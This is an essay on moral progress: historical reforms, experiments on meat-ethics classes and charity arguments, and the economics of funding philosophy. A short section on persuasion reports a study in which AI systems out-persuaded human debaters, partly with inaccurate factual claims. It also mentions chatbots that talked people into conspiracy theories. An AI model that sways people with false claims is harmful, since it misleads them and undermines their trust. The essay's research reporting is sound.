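Condorcet published an essay in favour of votes for women in 1790, and New Zealand became the first self-governing country to grant them in 1893. In Britain, John Stuart Mill proposed the change in 1867 and lost by 196 votes to 73. In 1911 MPs voted 255 to 88 for a limited bill, but it went no further, partly because each party worried about how the new voters would vote. Women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men in 1928. Party interests therefore helped delay the change for several years after most MPs had accepted the principle.

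Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in a 1959 national referendum, with 67% voting against, and approved it in 1971, with 66% in favour. It is hard to name an argument that they heard in 1971 but had not heard in 1959. Between the two votes, however, the government proposed signing the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage, which provoked protests and embarrassed the country. Appiah could reasonably claim this as a case of national honour contributing to moral change.

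Pollsters followed the change on same-sex marriage almost from the start. Gallup's surveys give the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise such marriages:

| Year | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 27 |
| 2004 | 42 |
| 2011 | 53 |
| 2015 | 60 |
| 2023 | 71 |
| 2025 | 68 |

The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage up to 2010 came from people changing their minds rather than from younger people replacing older ones. A common explanation is that more gay people came out, so more Americans learned they had a gay friend or relative. This is plausible but difficult to prove, because gay people are also more likely to come out to relatives who already seem sympathetic. It probably helped that legalizing same-sex marriage cost other people almost nothing, whereas ending slavery made sugar more expensive in Britain.

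### How long arguments waited

The next table compares an early published argument for each change with the first major law.

| Change | Early argument | First major law | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of British slavery | George Keith's tract against slaveholding, 1693 | Slave Trade Act, 1807 | 114 |
| End of footbinding | Che Ruoshui, 13th century | Chinese ban, 1912 | Over 600 |
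| Votes for women | Condorcet, 1790 | New Zealand, 1893 | 103 |
| Same-sex marriage | Andrew Sullivan, 1989 | Netherlands, 2001 | 12 |
| No killing of animals for food | Porphyry, about 270 | None | Over 1,750 so far |

The starting dates are all open to dispute. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop, condemned slave-owning in about 380, which would make the first gap more than 1,400 years. An American gay magazine discussed marriage in 1953, which would lengthen the 12-year gap to 48 years. The 12-year gap also doesn't show that moral change is speeding up, because campaigners for same-sex marriage were building on a much longer struggle to make gay sex legal.

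Even so, the slow step in these reforms seems to have been finding enough people to act on the arguments, rather than producing the arguments. The laws came long after the arguments, and most of the delay came before anyone organised. Keith's tract preceded the London committee by 94 years, and the committee then took 20 years to end the slave trade. Britain's first mass petition for women's votes, in 1866, came 76 years after Condorcet's essay, and it was another 52 years before women could vote.

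This is less certain than the table suggests. An early argument may have been too obscure or too weak to persuade anyone, and later writers may have supplied what it lacked, as Davis says of Kang. In all these cases, the right answer also now seems obvious. On questions where philosophers don't know the right answer, such as how to compare populations of different sizes, a lack of good arguments may well be the obstacle to progress.

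### Philosophers who were early, and philosophers who were wrong

An argument can also go unused because its author does not publish it. Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of sex between men, reasoning that it gave pleasure to those who took part and pain to nobody. He rejected the claims that it weakened men, reduced the population and led husbands to neglect their wives, and he held that other people's disgust was no ground for punishment. But he left the defence unpublished because he feared for his reputation, and scholars did not publish the full text until 1978. His argument played no part in France's decision to drop the crime from its penal code in 1791.

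Bentham was bolder about animals. In a footnote to a book published in 1789, he wrote that the question is not whether they can reason or talk, "but, Can they suffer?" He compared their treatment to that of slaves and hoped that the law would one day protect them. But in the same footnote he accepted killing them for food, because he thought a quick death at human hands was usually less painful than a natural one.

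Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He claimed that they can follow reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves, so they are better off with a master. He was replying to critics who said that slavery was unjust because it rested on force, so the argument against it was already circulating in the fourth century BC. John Locke defended slavery in the New World. Francis Hutcheson attacked slavery, yet recommended enslaving beggars and the idle poor in Britain.

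Dietrich's complaint that philosophers had to catch up with activists on slavery therefore applies to Aristotle and Locke but not to Condorcet or Bentham. Nobody seems to have checked whether philosophers did better on such questions than other educated people of their time. A historian could compare what a sample of philosophers wrote about slavery with what a sample of, say, lawyers or clergymen wrote in the same decades.

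### Reversals

Some of these gains did not last. France abolished slavery in the 1790s, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. This helped British abolitionists, who could then present their reform as proof that Britain was morally superior to France. New Jersey let women with enough property vote from 1776 and took the right away in 1807. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896, but after a new constitution imposed literacy and property tests, about 1,300 remained by 1904. The Soviet Union legalized sex between men in 1922 and made it a crime again in 1934. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among American Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025.

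None of the reversals in the older cases followed the discovery of a better argument. Napoleon wanted revenue from sugar, and white politicians in Louisiana wanted to stay in power. These cases are a problem for Huemer's picture of a steady trend. They only partly fit Buchanan and Powell's view that inclusion is fragile, because the people who took the rights away were often not under much threat.

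### Do the victors write the history?

The abolitionists' victory seems to have distorted the account of why Britain ended slavery much more than the judgment that ending it was good. A sceptic can say that Britons call abolition progress because the abolitionists won, and Britons certainly had reason to flatter themselves. Williams's followers had a point in 1984 when, at ceremonies marking 150 years since emancipation, they rejected the story of a nation acting out of pure benevolence. But they were disputing Britain's motives, and none of them thought that the slaves should have remained slaves.

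MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the objection is harder to answer, because it implies that people would now approve of slavery if the slaveholders had won. One check is to look only at evidence from before anyone knew who would win. In the 1770s Britons and Americans were both still profiting from slavery, yet each blamed the other for it. In the following century, fugitives went north without knowing whether slavery would be abolished. This evidence shows that slavery troubled many of those who gained from it and that its victims wanted to escape. To conclude that abolition was an improvement, one still has to assume that the victims' wishes count, but even slaveholders implicitly granted this modest assumption when they claimed that their slaves were content.

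Some reforms fail this kind of check. In the early twentieth century, many educated Americans regarded eugenics as enlightened. More than thirty states passed laws under which doctors sterilised over 60,000 people they considered unfit, many against their will. Later generations condemned the reformers, so political victory doesn't guarantee a good reputation. Reformers' confidence that they are on the side of progress is also poor evidence that they are right.

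### Farmed animals

Nobody knows yet how the history of farmed animals will turn out. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, roughly ten times as many as in 1961. Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019. Brown thinks eating meat is the best analogy to slavery in the eighteenth century, because people know it involves cruelty but continue out of custom. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) studied abolition specifically to find lessons for campaigners against animal farming.

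The analogy with slavery is weaker in one respect, because few Britons still defended slavery on principle by 1780, whereas nearly half of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 thought it permissible to eat meat. Some of them may think that animals matter less than people, or that a painless death does an animal no harm, and these views might be correct. But they do much less to justify the cages and sheds in which most farmed chickens live.

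If the earlier cases are any guide, the treatment of farm animals will change slowly, because nearly everyone would have to give something up and the animals can't petition or testify. In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved minimum space rules for hens, pigs and calves, which suggests that many people will vote for reforms they don't make in their own shopping. About 1.4 million people signed a petition asking the European Union to ban cages on farms. The British antislavery petitions of 1833 had about as many signatures, from a population less than a tenth the size. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a cage ban by 2023, but it missed that date. Gallup found that 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023, although philosophers published many arguments against eating meat during those years.

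## Experiments on whether moral argument changes belief and conduct

Historians can only estimate how much moral argument contributed to abolition, because they can't observe what would have happened without the antislavery pamphlets of the 1790s. Experimenters can give an argument to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups do. Until recently, hardly anyone had tried this with ordinary philosophy teaching. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found so little research on the question that he could conclude almost nothing.

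### A class on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, ran an experiment in four large introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week in 2017, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an eleven-minute video at home. Cokelet and Singer expected these students to buy substantially less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

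About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Only one student clearly seemed to have turned vegetarian, so the fall came from many students eating a little less meat.

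It is less clear that the argument caused the fall. Students' opinions about factory-farmed meat were only weakly correlated with what they bought (r = −0.13), so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. All the teaching assistants in the meat groups were vegetarians who had chosen the topic, so students may have been copying them, or reacting to the video. As a second measure, the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. In each group, 10% of the students who used a voucher bought a vegetarian or vegan item, but students used only a third of the vouchers, too few to rule out a difference of about six percentage points.

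In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tested these explanations on 730 students in autumn 2019. This time every group discussed meat, about half of the groups watched the video in class, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers compared the students' receipts with those of 226 other students who were not taking the courses. For both studies, the table gives the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

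| Year | Group | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Meat ethics, video optional | 52 | 45 |
| 2017 | Charity ethics | 52 | 52 |
| 2019 | Meat ethics with video | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | Meat ethics without video | 50 | 47 |
| 2019 | Not in the courses | 52 | 53 |

Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut back about as much as the others, so imitation probably doesn't explain the effect. The video may explain part of it, because purchases fell much more among students who had watched it. It made no detectable difference to opinion. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54% across students who watched the video and those who didn't. Without the video, the fall in purchases shown in the table is small enough to be chance, although meat's share of all purchases fell from 30% to 25%, which was just statistically significant. Only 113 of the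 730 students had usable receipts. The evidence that the whole package changes what students eat is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that reading and discussion alone do so is thin.

The 2019 study also suggests that other people had a large influence on students' choices. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

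### How long the effects last

The Riverside students were still buying less meat several weeks after the class, but the records ended soon afterwards. The longest study, at Occidental College, also in California, tested a different argument. Five of ten economics classes there heard a talk about how meat production affects the climate, and also about the health benefits of eating less meat. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, 2023) reports that those students' meat consumption fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years. The news report *Students ate less meat in the three years after hearing talk* (2023) gives this reduction as about 9%.

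Accounts conflict on whether the effect at Occidental lasted through the first year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say meat purchases slowly returned to about their earlier level by the end of the year. The researchers' own summary, reprinted in The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, reports that the effect weakened but remained statistically significant all year. Students in the classes that didn't hear the talk also bought noticeably more meat from the start, and with only ten classes, chance differences between them could distort the comparison.

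Other effects have faded quickly. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* (Marty, Biehlmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a pledge to eat less meat for a month with 366 French university students. Those who took the challenge ate less meat during the month, but three months later they no longer differed from the control group.

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies, with about 87,000 participants, that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in a treated group ate less meat and other animal products than about 53% of the control group. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of 0.03. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and when the researchers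 corrected for this, the overall average fell to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

On the same scale, the fall at Riverside in 2017 was about 0.13, if each purchase counts as a separate observation. A required reading and a discussion take more attention than a leaflet, so a class may work better than most interventions. Estimates from small studies can also be too high. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* reports a study of 39 people in which those who watched a video about the environmental costs of animal farming were 2.5 times as likely as the control group to spend a voucher on a vegetarian or vegan meal. The effect was weaker in a second study, with 102 people.

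### Arguments for giving to charity

Arguments for charity at first seemed to have no effect on donations. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) describes four online experiments in which people read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child helped by donations, both, or a neutral text. Moving stories raised donations in this line of research, but ordinary arguments on their own did not.

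Schwitzgebel wondered whether he and his colleagues had written unconvincing arguments. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman therefore offered a $1,000 prize, half of which would go to charity, for an argument that raised donations without telling a story or relying on vivid emotion. Schwitzgebel reports that they received about 100 entries, tried 20 of them on some 2,500 people in April 2020, and then tested the best five again. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of receiving $10 and decided beforehand how much of it to give away. People who read part of a school physics textbook gave an average of $2.58, while the averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98.

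In the winning entry, Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer write that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more, if they could, to save their own child's sight. They conclude that the reader should give, since the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of the reader's own child. This argument raised donations by 54%, but because nine out of ten participants received nothing to donate, the increase cost the average reader an expected 14 cents. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone gave more the following month. It also doesn't show that this argument was the best, because the differences between the five arguments could be due to chance.

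The organisers later tested 90 of the entries on about 9,000 people. Entries that answered objections to giving raised slightly less than the others, $3.29 compared with $3.45. Answering objections was one of twenty features they examined, so the difference may well be a fluke. If it is real, leaving out something a careful reader would want to know can make an argument more effective.

An argument can also move people away from its conclusion. In the 2017 class study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, students in the charity groups read an essay by Singer against spending money on luxuries. Those students were less inclined than the meat groups to say they would avoid such spending. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

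### Ethicists' conduct and philosophers' judgment

If hearing more moral arguments reliably made people behave better, ethicists should behave better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the two groups on many kinds of conduct, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and littering at conferences, and found no overall difference. In a separate study, Schwitzgebel found that recent, fairly obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy.

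According to Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. The three groups differed much less in what they reported eating.

Students seem to respond to arguments that leave their professors unmoved. The professors may have already made whatever changes they were going to make when they were students themselves. Schwitzgebel also suggests that people aim to behave about as well as their peers, and ethicists' peers are mostly not ethicists. The professors also chose their own fields, so the comparison can't show how the ethicists would have behaved in another one. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved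 no better on most issues. The exception was meat, which they reported eating less often.

In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers judge moral arguments better than other people do, even if they don't act on them. They showed several hundred philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Order shouldn't affect whether an act is wrong, but it influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles they then endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, roughly the view that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. In a second study, published in 2015, order still affected philosophers' verdicts after the researchers had asked them to stop and reflect, and it affected the verdicts of those who claimed expertise on these dilemmas.

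Findings of this type have a poor replication record, but the order effect on the trolley problem in the 2020 survey of philosophers supports this one. The survey found hardly any other order effects, so the problem may be largely confined to dilemmas of this kind. But ethicists use these dilemmas, among other cases, to test their theories. A philosopher who gives up a principle after considering them may be responding partly to which one came first.

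### Persuasion and truth

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten questions about British policy. People rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, it still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

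The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the coached debaters' message length and writing speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. Across the experiments, the number of claims a persuader made predicted how far opinion moved, and accurate claims were no more strongly associated with persuasion than inaccurate ones. How strongly listeners suspected their partner of making things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

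The researchers also compared one AI model with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people received another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

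An argument's success in persuading people supports its conclusion only to the extent that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. Suppose that listeners accept 60% of sound arguments and 55% of unsound ones. A listener's acceptance then raises the odds that an argument is sound by only 9%. In these conversations, false claims apparently persuaded people as well as true ones did. Other experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite used chatbots to talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them. A commenter on the charity contest similarly objected that one could run the same competition for any action one wanted people to take.

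Persuasion might be a better sign of truth if someone challenged the persuader. In van Inwagen's imagined debate, an opponent answers each argument before the agnostics decide, but the people in these chats heard only one side. The Riverside classes came a little closer to his test because the teaching assistants presented objections and encouraged debate, although the assigned reading was one-sided.

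### The illusion of moral decline

To find out whether moral arguments have improved a whole society, researchers would need to measure its morality over decades, and they can't simply ask people whether it has improved. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected surveys from at least 60 countries in which people said that morality was getting worse. Americans had been saying so for about seventy years. But when surveys asked people how they and those around them were behaving at the time, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades.

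Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the mismatch to two biases. People hear more about others' bad behaviour than their good behaviour, so the present looks bad. The emotions attached to bad memories also fade faster than those attached to good ones, so the past looks better than it was. This explanation fits the finding that people are less inclined to see a decline among those they know personally, since what they know about those people isn't limited to bad news.

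The surveys are an imperfect measure of morality because their questions are mostly about everyday decency, which leaves out changes such as the end of segregation or the growth of factory farming. People may also judge by the standards of their time. Treatment that a woman called respectful in 1965 might strike her granddaughter as insulting, so steady answers could hide a real improvement. Mastroianni and Gilbert's results give good reason to distrust the common impression of decline, but they don't show that morality overall has stayed the same. Confident beliefs that a society has become morally better need the same kind of check.

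### From students to societies

None of these experiments can show that people changed their conduct for the better. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. A reader who shares that view can regard the fall in meat purchases as moral progress, but the fall isn't evidence that the view is correct, since a class on eugenics in the 1920s would probably have influenced students too.

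It is also hard to infer what would happen if the same arguments reached a whole country. If a tenth of the population took a class and responded like the Riverside students of 2017, the share of food purchases containing meat would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect might be larger if people copied one another, as they seemed to do with the pledge. It might be smaller if meat producers campaigned against the change, or if other people are harder to persuade than those who choose to go to university in California.

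The experiments also measured what people bought and donated, whereas the abolitionists won largely through petitions and votes. Many people vote for animal-welfare standards that they don't apply to their own shopping, so an argument with a small effect on purchases could have a larger effect on the law. Researchers could test this by tracking how students vote in the next relevant referendum. US counts of vegetarians, which have not risen since 1999, are a poor test of whether such classes work, because hardly any students became vegetarian even when the classes led them to eat less meat.

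## Whether more money and more researchers would help

Existing arguments change most people's views only a little, and many philosophical questions still lack an argument that settles them. A donor or government could respond by funding more philosophy. How much that would help depends partly on how many people already work on these questions and how much another person would contribute.

### The size of the profession

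The best figures come from the United States. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Philosophy Departments*, 744 departments awarded philosophy degrees in autumn 2023. They employed 8,620 people, about 63% of them tenured or on the tenure track. The departments made 410 permanent hires for that academic year, after losing an average of 620 staff a year over the previous two years.

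It is hard to tell whether the profession has grown. The figures for 2012–13 in Daily Nous' *AAAS Philosophy Report* (2014) add up to 7,830 staff. The Academy's survey for 2017, *Profile of Philosophy Departments (HDS 3)*, counted 6,735, but it covered only departments that were already granting degrees in 2012.

Doctorates are easier to track. *Women Earned 37% of U.S. Philosophy Doctorates in 2024* (2025) gives 2,419 American doctorates in philosophy for 2010–14, 2,424 for 2015–19 and 2,144 for 2020–24. The last figure leaves out two small categories that the government's survey introduced in 2021, so part of the fall may be due to classification. Doctorates in all subjects have grown by an average of 3% a year since 1958, a sevenfold increase, according to *U.S. doctorate awards*, a report from the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering (NCSES). Philosophy now accounts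 for less than 1% of the total.

Philosophers also publish far more than they used to. In *Philosophy's Happiness Literature*, Prinzing found 320 philosophy journals in a standard database. The number of papers published in the 50 most cited has grown since the 1950s, though more slowly between 1980 and 2000. Eight leading journals in the philosophy of science published about six times as many articles a year in the 2010s as in the 1930s. The PhilPapers index lists more than 2.7 million books and articles. Part of the growth probably reflects incentives. *Publish or perish the thought* (2016) points out that departments used to expect a book from a tenure candidate and now expect a set of papers.

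Nobody seems to have counted the world's philosophers over several decades. Figures on research funding are even scarcer, and there is no good comparison of what a typical philosopher and a typical physicist receive. In 2023, 93% of American departments gave their tenured and tenure-track philosophers some research support, but the Academy's summary doesn't give the amounts. Philosophers rarely need laboratories, so extra money would mostly pay for people's time.

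### What an extra researcher adds

Economists who study growth often assume that the knowledge a field gains in a year equals:

c × Rᵃ × Kᵇ

Here R is the number of researchers, K is the existing stock of knowledge and c is a constant. The exponent a is below one because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.

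Suppose the exponent a is one half. Ten times as many researchers would then speed the field up by √10, or about 3.2 times, so a question that would have taken 30 years would take about nine and a half. Each researcher would contribute only about a third as much as before, and making the field ten times faster would take a hundred times as many people. The result depends heavily on a, since the same tenfold increase in staff would speed the field up 5.6 times if a were 0.75 but only 1.8 times if it were 0.25. Nobody seems to have estimated the exponent for philosophy.

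The other exponent, b, determines whether later steps take longer. If a field of constant size needs ten years to go from one unit of knowledge to two, the third unit takes about six years when b is 1 and about seventeen when b is −1. Ten times as many researchers would divide both times by 3.2.

No one has measured the stock of philosophical knowledge, so these formulas can't produce a forecast for philosophy. Counting papers wouldn't measure it, because one paper may refute another and both would count. The equation also assumes that researchers can answer the question, and van Inwagen doubts that they can answer the big ones.

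Recruitment is a more practical limit. American universities award about 430 philosophy doctorates a year. At that rate, they would need about 180 years to fill ten times as many philosophy posts as they have now, even if nobody retired.

### Falling productivity and crowded fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the growth rate in various industries, products and firms by the number of researchers, and finds that research productivity, measured this way, has been falling sharply. Chip makers have kept doubling the density of computer chips, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to a summary quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*, research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

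These results depend on taking steady percentage growth as the benchmark, which Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions. Suppose a fixed group of researchers makes ten discoveries every year. After their first 100 discoveries, knowledge grows by 10% a year, and after 200, it grows by 5%. Bloom and colleagues' method would show the group's productivity halving, even though it still makes ten discoveries a year.

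Philosophers have no quantity like chip density that anyone expects to keep doubling, so the economists' figures don't apply to philosophy. The underlying worry might still apply, because philosophers may have found the easy arguments first, as chip designers found the easy improvements. But philosophers also keep finding new problems. Parfit's repugnant conclusion, for example, gave ethicists a problem about which they proved theorems within a few years. The economists' findings are a reason to expect diminishing returns in philosophy, but they don't show how fast the returns diminish.

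Adding researchers might also make a field slower to notice good ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014. The table gives its estimates for fields of different sizes.

| Papers a year in the field | Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | Papers that disrupt earlier work (%) |
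|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49 |
| 10,000 | – | 27 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13 |

Citations in electrical engineering also became more concentrated as the field grew. When it published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on famous papers, and that authors tie their work to those papers to get it published. They also suggest that new ideas arriving at the same time compete for attention, so none gets enough.

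Fields usually get older as they get bigger, so age could explain some of this. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but they can't rule out other causes. They also concede that a stable list of leading papers need not mean stagnation. For example, the most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, and it describes a way to measure protein. People cite it because they use the method.

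A paper counts as disruptive if the later papers citing it mostly don't cite its references. Later papers with longer reference lists are more likely to cite both the paper and its references, so disruption scores can fall even if papers are as original as ever. This weakness matters especially for philosophy, where reference lists have grown a great deal. Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas*, took the ten most-cited papers of each decade from five leading journals of analytic philosophy and found that the average number of references rose from 8.8 in the 1950s to 44.1 in the 2000s.

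If the 320 philosophy journals average 30 articles a year, philosophers publish nearly 10,000 papers a year, enough for crowding to matter by Chu and Evans's estimates. But philosophers work in much smaller specialities, and a study reposted by Philosophy News found their citations less concentrated on a few papers than its author had expected. On the other hand, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the research, suggests that results a small laboratory can check still spread quickly in large fields, while new theories have difficulty spreading. Philosophers mostly offer theories, so crowding may still affect them. Because Chu and Evans published their figures by subject, someone could test philosophy separately.

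### Divided labour without shared results

Philosophers also have to put their findings together. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Lewis Ross of the London School of Economics argues that they have divided up their work as scientists do but, unlike scientists, refuse to rely on one another's results.

Someone who wants to know what makes acts right might start with consequentialism and then ask which consequences matter. If the answer is well-being, she has to ask what well-being consists of, whether something can be good for a person who doesn't enjoy it, and how to measure the total. Each question has its own literature and divides into narrower questions, which fewer and fewer people read about. Dividing the work makes sense if specialists can later combine their answers. Since nobody can check thousands of papers, the specialists would have to take many of each other's answers on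 trust.

Physicists routinely take results from a respected laboratory on trust. Many philosophers think it improper to settle a question about God or duty by asking an expert, and on the big questions another expert would probably give a different answer. Readers can be convinced by an argument without trusting its author, as they were by Gettier's cases, but they have to work through each paper to do so, and most papers never get that attention. So philosophers spend years on narrow questions, and hardly anyone uses their answers to settle the broad ones. Ross thinks this threatens to make both their careers and the organisation of the profession absurd.

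If he is right, hiring more philosophers would mainly produce more unread papers. The stock of knowledge, K in the economists' equation, could then grow without helping the next researcher much.

Petrovich classified the purpose of each reference in the 60 papers he studied. Overall, 37.9% supported the author's argument and 23.1% criticised the work cited, so philosophers evidently do draw on one another's work. But most of the growth came from references that only survey the field, which rose from 1.5 per paper in the 1950s to 20.1 in the 2000s. Supporting references rose from 4.0 to 13.4, so their share fell from about 45% to 30%. Petrovich concludes that the literature accumulated without a matching rise in consensus, perhaps because the subject broke up into subfields. This pattern is consistent with Ross's account but doesn't prove it, since sixty famous papers are a small and unusual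 sample, and an author who cites a paper in support may have checked its argument herself.

Philosophers are more willing to rely on scientists than on one another. Daily Nous' *Philosophy* reports another study by Prinzing, covering 38,442 articles in 21 leading journals. The share citing any empirical research rose from under 10% in the early 1970s to over 50% in the 2020s. Longer reference lists explain some of this rise. Even so, philosophers seem to have no general objection to using results they can't check, but they lack a good enough reason to trust one another's.

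Ross offers a partial solution. Philosophers who share assumptions and methods can reasonably rely on one another's work. A social choice theorist can use a colleague's theorem, and someone who judges health policies by their effect on well-being can use a like-minded colleague's analysis of a treatment. Ross thinks these small communities make progress more than the profession as a whole does. A community that began from the right assumptions may already know the answer to a big question, even though everyone else disagrees. Its members were lucky to join it, but Ross argues that they can still have knowledge, just as he knows the science he learned at school even though he was lucky to attend one that taught him more science than creationism.

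The comparison with school leaves out that outsiders can tell the school's science lessons were better, because scientists' predictions come true. They rarely have a test like that for rival philosophical communities. Ross accepts that most of these communities are probably wrong, and that a philosopher in one can often hope only to help somebody else find the truth.

If ten communities of equal size hold incompatible views and a donor doubles all their budgets, at least nine-tenths of the new money goes to people who are wrong. Some of that money may still be useful, since the communities might find flaws in one another's theories. One community might also reach the truth sooner, but the donor would have no good way to tell which one had.

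### Where more people could make a difference

An extra person should make the most difference on a question that hardly anyone is working on. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the second person to join a field adds 41% as much as the first, while the hundred-and-first adds 5%. Philosophers can leave even a central topic nearly untouched for half a century. Prinzing found no growth in papers on happiness and well-being in the leading journals until about 2000, when the number rose sharply. The count doesn't show whether philosophers now understand happiness better.

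Very small groups have also had large effects. Church and Turing answered Hilbert and Ackermann's question about logic without a big research programme, and Gettier changed epistemology with one short paper. A dozen of the right people might therefore achieve more than a thousand others. But historians remember the small groups that succeeded, and a donor has to choose among groups before knowing which will. It was also unusual that, in both cases, other experts could quickly see that the answer was good.

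Some able people who might have become philosophers are presumably doing something else. The share of American students taking philosophy degrees is at an all-time low, according to *eek the plummeting philosophy major*. Better pay and more secure posts could draw some able people back to philosophy, but nobody knows how many, or how good their work would be.

AI companies have started to compete for the same people. Steinbauer (2026), in *News*, reports growing demand from technology companies for philosophers with expertise in ethics, reasoning and AI safety. Steinbauer also cites 2024 unemployment rates of 5.1% for American philosophy graduates and 7% for computer science graduates. These rates are weak evidence about this kind of hiring, because most philosophy graduates never work as philosophers.

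A company can act on an answer without waiting for the profession to agree, which removes one of the slowest steps. It also has urgent questions that few academics have studied. However, it can keep its philosophers' work confidential, and they have a reason to avoid conclusions that would be expensive for their employer. When it hires from a university, the university also loses a philosopher. Whether such hiring speeds up philosophy as a whole will depend largely on how much of the work the companies publish.

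### Ways to spend the money

There is little evidence on which ways of funding philosophy work best. Prizes suit questions where the judges can recognise a right answer. In the contest for an argument that raises charitable donations, the organisers could pick a winner by counting the money each argument raised. A prize for a new impossibility theorem in population ethics could work as well, because logicians can check a proof. Judges have no comparable way to check a solution to the problem of free will, so a prize for one would go to the essay they found most persuasive.

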